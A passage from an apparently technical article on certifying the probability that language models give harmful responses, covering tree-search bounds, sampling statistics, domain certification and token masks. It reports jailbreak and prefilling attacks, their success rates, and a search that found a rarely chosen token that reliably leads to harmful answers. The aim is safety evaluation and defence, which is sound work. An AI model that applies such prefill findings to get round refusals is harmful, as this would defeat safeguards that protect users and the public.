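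At each step, the software picks the most probable unresolved branch. If the branch is a finished response, the judge labels it. If it is unfinished, the software runs the model once and adds a branch for each possible next token. The probability of harm is at least the total probability of the branches labeled harmful, and at most that total plus the probability of all unresolved branches.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a colleague's home address, and the judge counts any response containing the address as harmful. To keep the example short, we treat the address as a single token.

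| Step | Safe | Harmful | Unresolved | Harm lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the prompt: "Sorry" 0.70, "Sure" 0.20, other openings 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Run it after "Sorry": the response ends 0.62, continues 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Judge the finished response "Sorry" | 0.62 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 and 0.38 |
| Run it after "Sure": the address 0.05, anything else 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.05 and 0.38 |

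In the last step, the judge can label the branch harmful before the response ends, because no later token can remove the address. For other kinds of harm, labeling early depends on the assumption that harmful text stays harmful.

The result disproves the claim that the risk is at most 1%. But it can't prove that the risk is at most 10%, because a third of the probability is unresolved. Proving that would require finding safe responses with a total probability of at least 90%, while disproving it would require finding harmful responses with a total probability above 10%.

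BEAVER stops when no unresolved end has a probability above a chosen tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that always taking the most probable end reaches any tolerance with the fewest runs of the model. To save memory, BEAVER also discards unlikely tokens, but it counts their probability as unresolved, so the bounds stay valid.

### What did BEAVER establish about real models?

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks with 300 prompts each. The prompts included instructions designed to make the models misbehave. In the first task, a response fails if it contains one of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of the company's emails. In the second, it fails if a toxicity classifier scores the text from the start up to any point at 0.5 or more. In the third, it fails if fixed rules detect insecure code.

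The table gives the average lower and upper bounds on failure for the first two tasks. For the third, it gives how many prompts BEAVER proved risky (a failure probability above 10%), proved safe, or left undecided.

| Model | Leaked address, 16 tokens | Toxic text, 32 tokens | Insecure code, 32 tokens: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3–48.7% | 9.2–31.6% | 103 / 54 / 143 |
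| Gemma-3-12B | 46.4–47.3% | 68.3–96.9% | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.7–53.0% | 60.6–99.6% | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 51.4–53.4% | 21.4–43.4% | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47.7–49.0% | 76.3–97.8% | 155 / 25 / 120 |

The bounds for email addresses are tight because an address is short and the model assigns high probability to only a few. A sentence can continue in many more ways, which leaves much more of the probability unresolved. A prompt that counts as safe here may also fail almost one time in ten, far too often for a public chatbot.

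Refusals are hard to certify. In another experiment, Wadhwa and colleagues let a reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, write its reasoning and then bounded the risk of toxic text in the answer. In 301 cases the reasoning ended with a decision to refuse. BEAVER proved 9 of those answers risky and only 1 safe, leaving 291 undecided, because the model could word each refusal in many ways, each too improbable for the search to reach.

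A stricter tolerance narrows the gap between the bounds, but requires many more model runs. For toxic text from Qwen3-4B, reducing the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the average number of runs per prompt from 82 to 4,068 and shrank the gap only from 27 to 18 percentage points.

Length is a more basic obstacle. If a model never gives any token a probability above 90%, even its most likely 66-token response has a probability below 0.001, the tolerance used for toxic text and insecure code. BEAVER would then leave every longer response unresolved. In the experiments, a response that reached the length limit counted as finished, so a 32-token certificate covers only the opening of a long answer, which is also the part that refusal training affects most.

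The number of prompts BEAVER can decide depends heavily on the decoding rule. At temperature 1, it left 104 of 300 toxicity prompts undecided for Qwen3-4B. With a temperature of 0.7 and only the most likely tokens allowed, it left 21. When the software always took the single most likely token, there was only one response per prompt to check, and no prompts remained undecided. A company that fixes its decoding rule could therefore certify much more than someone who releases the weights, because anyone who downloads them can choose another rule.

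The theorem also assumes exact token probabilities. In practice, the computed probabilities varied slightly between runs, and 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts changed category when the researchers repeated the experiment.

### Model checking with a Markov chain

Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, 2026) build a similar tree and pass it to PRISM, a standard program that computes exact probabilities for Markov chains. Their tree drops any token with a probability below 0.5%, any path with a probability below 0.01% and anything beyond 20 tokens. They prove that the true probability of a property lies between the probability found in the tree and that probability plus the total probability of everything dropped.

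PRISM's advantage over BEAVER is that it accepts questions about the order of events, such as how likely harmful text is to appear after a refusal has begun. Spieker and colleagues studied manufacturing plans and molecules instead of harmful text, and their models were very small by current standards.

The first was a four-layer network that lists the steps for making a part, using a vocabulary of 53 tokens. In the version trained on 10% of the data, no path in the tree put the steps in the wrong order. But the tree dropped 15.5% of the probability on average, so the theorem guarantees only that the model gets the order wrong at most 15.5% of the time. Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that finding no violation doesn't prove there are none.

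The second model, which wrote chemical structures as text, had 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. On a laptop, building the tree took an average of 8 minutes per prompt and checking it took 43 seconds. For the 90 prompts where the tree contained at least one valid molecule, finished responses accounted for only 24.8% of the probability. BEAVER has the same difficulty with toxic text, but here it appeared with a much smaller vocabulary and at most 20 tokens.

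### Bounds that can only show danger

The bounds of Nazeri and colleagues extend to 128 tokens, but they are only lower bounds on the probability of a harmful response. They search for harmful responses and add up the probabilities of those they find. To search efficiently, they favor partial responses whose hidden states resemble those of known harmful answers. If this guidance is poor, the bound is looser but still valid.

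Each experiment took about an hour on one H100 graphics processor, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens for each setting. In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama-3.2-3B for the ingredients of an explosive. At temperature 1, the search proved that the chance of a harmful response was at least 4 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful responses and gave an upper bound of 5.2% with 95% confidence. The two bounds differ by a factor of more than 100,000, so the actual risk is almost unknown.

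A lower bound can prove that a model is not perfectly safe, but no amount of searching will turn it into a proof of safety. The search can still find useful examples. In one case, it found a token that the model rarely chose but that reliably led to harmful responses once chosen, which makes it a good prefill.

### What do 3,000 clean responses prove?

Sampling needs no tree. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n independent responses are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

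p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 3,000 clean responses, the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. (Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version of the formula, which gives 0.12%.) Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million clean responses.

This method works for responses of any length. Each response can run to 2,000 tokens, the judge can read the finished text, and the tester doesn't need the model's weights.

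The bound holds only for prompts drawn from the same distribution as the samples. Suppose one user in 5,000 asks a question that the model always answers harmfully. The overall failure rate is then 0.02%, so a certified bound of 0.1% is correct, but it doesn't protect against someone who learns which question to ask. A test with 3,000 random prompts would miss that question about 55% of the time.

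Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts risky as a sampling method did. But that method added up the exact probabilities of the different responses it drew, which is a slow way to cover a varied distribution. They didn't compare BEAVER with the statistical bound. Under that bound, if seven out of ten sampled responses are toxic, the failure rate is above one third with 95% confidence, which is more than enough to call the prompt risky. For such prompts, BEAVER's advantage is that its result doesn't depend on which responses happen to be sampled.

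Angell and colleagues estimate the risk of rare failures with fewer samples by drawing them from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They weight each harmful response by how much less likely the original model is to write it. If the unsafe version writes a response with probability 0.2 and the original with probability 0.00002, each occurrence counts as 0.0001 of a failure. This lets them estimate risks of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But these estimates don't certify safety, because they can be too low if the unsafe version rarely writes some kind of harmful response that the original writes.

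### What would certify resistance to prefilling?

To resist prefilling, a prompt x has to be in the robust safe set. If W contains the openings an attacker may supply, a certificate must show that

h(x, a) ≤ ε for every a in W.

Tests that start from the prompt alone measure h(x), which averages over the openings the model would write itself. Neither this average nor one over an attacker's openings is enough, because an attacker can choose the most effective opening. *Lumos* (2025) certifies how often a model stays safe under randomly chosen jailbreaks. For ten prompts given to Llama-3.2-3B, the lower and upper bounds on this probability averaged 39% and 90%. Even tight bounds would not show how the model handles the worst jailbreak.

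An average over models can hide just as much. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), a new training method cut the average success rate of prefilling attacks from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models and prefills of 5 to 25 tokens. But attacks on one of the trained models, Llama3-8B, still succeeded at least 83.5% of the time at every prefill length.

If W is a short list, one can bound the risk for each opening separately. Struppek and colleagues used 179 requests and 115 openings, which combine into 20,585 starting prefixes. At the speed Wadhwa and colleagues report for 32-token responses, BEAVER could process them in about a day on one graphics processor, though it would probably leave many undecided.

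Sampling would take much longer. Having 95% confidence that all 20,585 prefixes stay below 0.1% requires about 12,900 clean responses per prefix, or about 266 million in total. If W contains every possible 25-token opening, there are about 10¹²⁸ prefixes, so neither method is possible.

### A bound that holds for every prompt

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents VALID, a method that avoids checking prompts one by one. It is meant for chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions. VALID adds a small guide model that is trained only on text about the permitted subject and is never given the user's prompt.

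Let L(y | x) be the main model's probability of writing response y to prompt x, and G(y) the guide's probability of the same response. The software accepts a response of N tokens only if

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y),

where the developer chooses k. If the software rejects the response, it tries again, up to T times, and then declines to answer. On each try, the chance of producing a particular y that passes this test is at most the right-hand side. The whole system therefore writes y with probability at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y), whatever the prompt is, because the attacker controls x but has no influence on G(y).

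For example, suppose an off-topic response has 20 tokens and the guide gives each a probability of 0.01, so G(y) is 10⁻⁴⁰. With k = 5 and one try, the bound is about 10⁻¹⁰. If the attacker supplies the opening of the response, that opening can count as part of x, and the bound still holds for the text that follows.

Guaranteeing a bound of 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic response in a test set made the medical version reject 15% of good medical responses and lowered its score on a medical benchmark from 73.4% to 66.7%. A bound of 10⁻¹⁰ lowered the score to 47.7%.

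The bound applies to each response separately, which is a serious limitation. If a harmful answer has 10¹² different wordings and each has a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the bounds add up to 100, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues explain that they can't add up the bounds for all forbidden responses, because there are too many and nobody can list them precisely.

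They also acknowledge that the guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. VALID can therefore keep a medical chatbot from discussing tax fraud more easily than from recommending a dangerous dose. A general assistant would be even harder to keep safe, since its permitted subjects include chemistry and computer security.

### Which properties can a mask enforce exactly?

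A mask sets the probabilities of forbidden tokens to zero before the software draws the next token. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) gives the usual rule for deciding which tokens to forbid. If a grammar defines the valid texts, a token is allowed only if the text can still be completed as a valid one after the token is added, and the end marker is allowed only if the text is already valid.

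Suppose the response must be a real date, written one character at a time. After "2026-02-", the mask blocks "3". The text "2026-02-3" would not break a rule yet, but it could not be completed as a valid date because February never has 30 days.

In control theory terms, the prefixes that still have a valid ending form a viability kernel, and the mask makes this kernel forward invariant. *ChopChop* (2025) describes the same invariant, that the text so far can always be completed. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, under stated assumptions, its checker allows exactly the prefixes that have a valid ending. This guarantee holds for every prompt and random draw, and it requires no estimate of the model's behavior.

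Masks can enforce a data format, limit the output to a fixed list of choices or block particular strings. For instance, a mask could cut the leak rate for the 3,294 Enron addresses from about one half to exactly zero. The model could still write an address with "at" in place of the @ sign, which neither the mask nor the judge in that experiment would catch.

"Harmful" is different because no grammar defines it. According to *ChopChop*, masking is sound if software can soundly check the constraint. Developers can replace "harmful" with "flagged by this classifier", but the mask then enforces only the classifier's verdicts, including its mistakes, as the barrier filter does. A mask on the text also can't account for who is asking or what they already know.

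*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) adds that a mask doesn't guarantee that the response will end or that its content is correct. If the length limit cuts off a response, the grammar may not accept the unfinished text.

A mask also checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to write it. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) points out that masking therefore gives different probabilities from sampling whole responses and keeping only the valid ones. In the invented chain, a perfect mask against harm would still let the model begin to comply 1% of the time, because it could still refuse afterward. Among the unmasked responses that end safely, only 0.1% begin with compliance.

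A mask can, however, enforce the fixed refusal described earlier after the label "REFUSE". If the model must begin with either "REFUSE" or "COMPLY", each a single token, harm can then only follow "COMPLY". One run of the model on the prompt gives the exact probability of "COMPLY". If it is 0.3%, the risk of harm is at most 0.3%, however long the response is. This bound needs neither a tree nor samples, but it covers only one prompt at a time, and it fails if an attacker can prefill "COMPLY".
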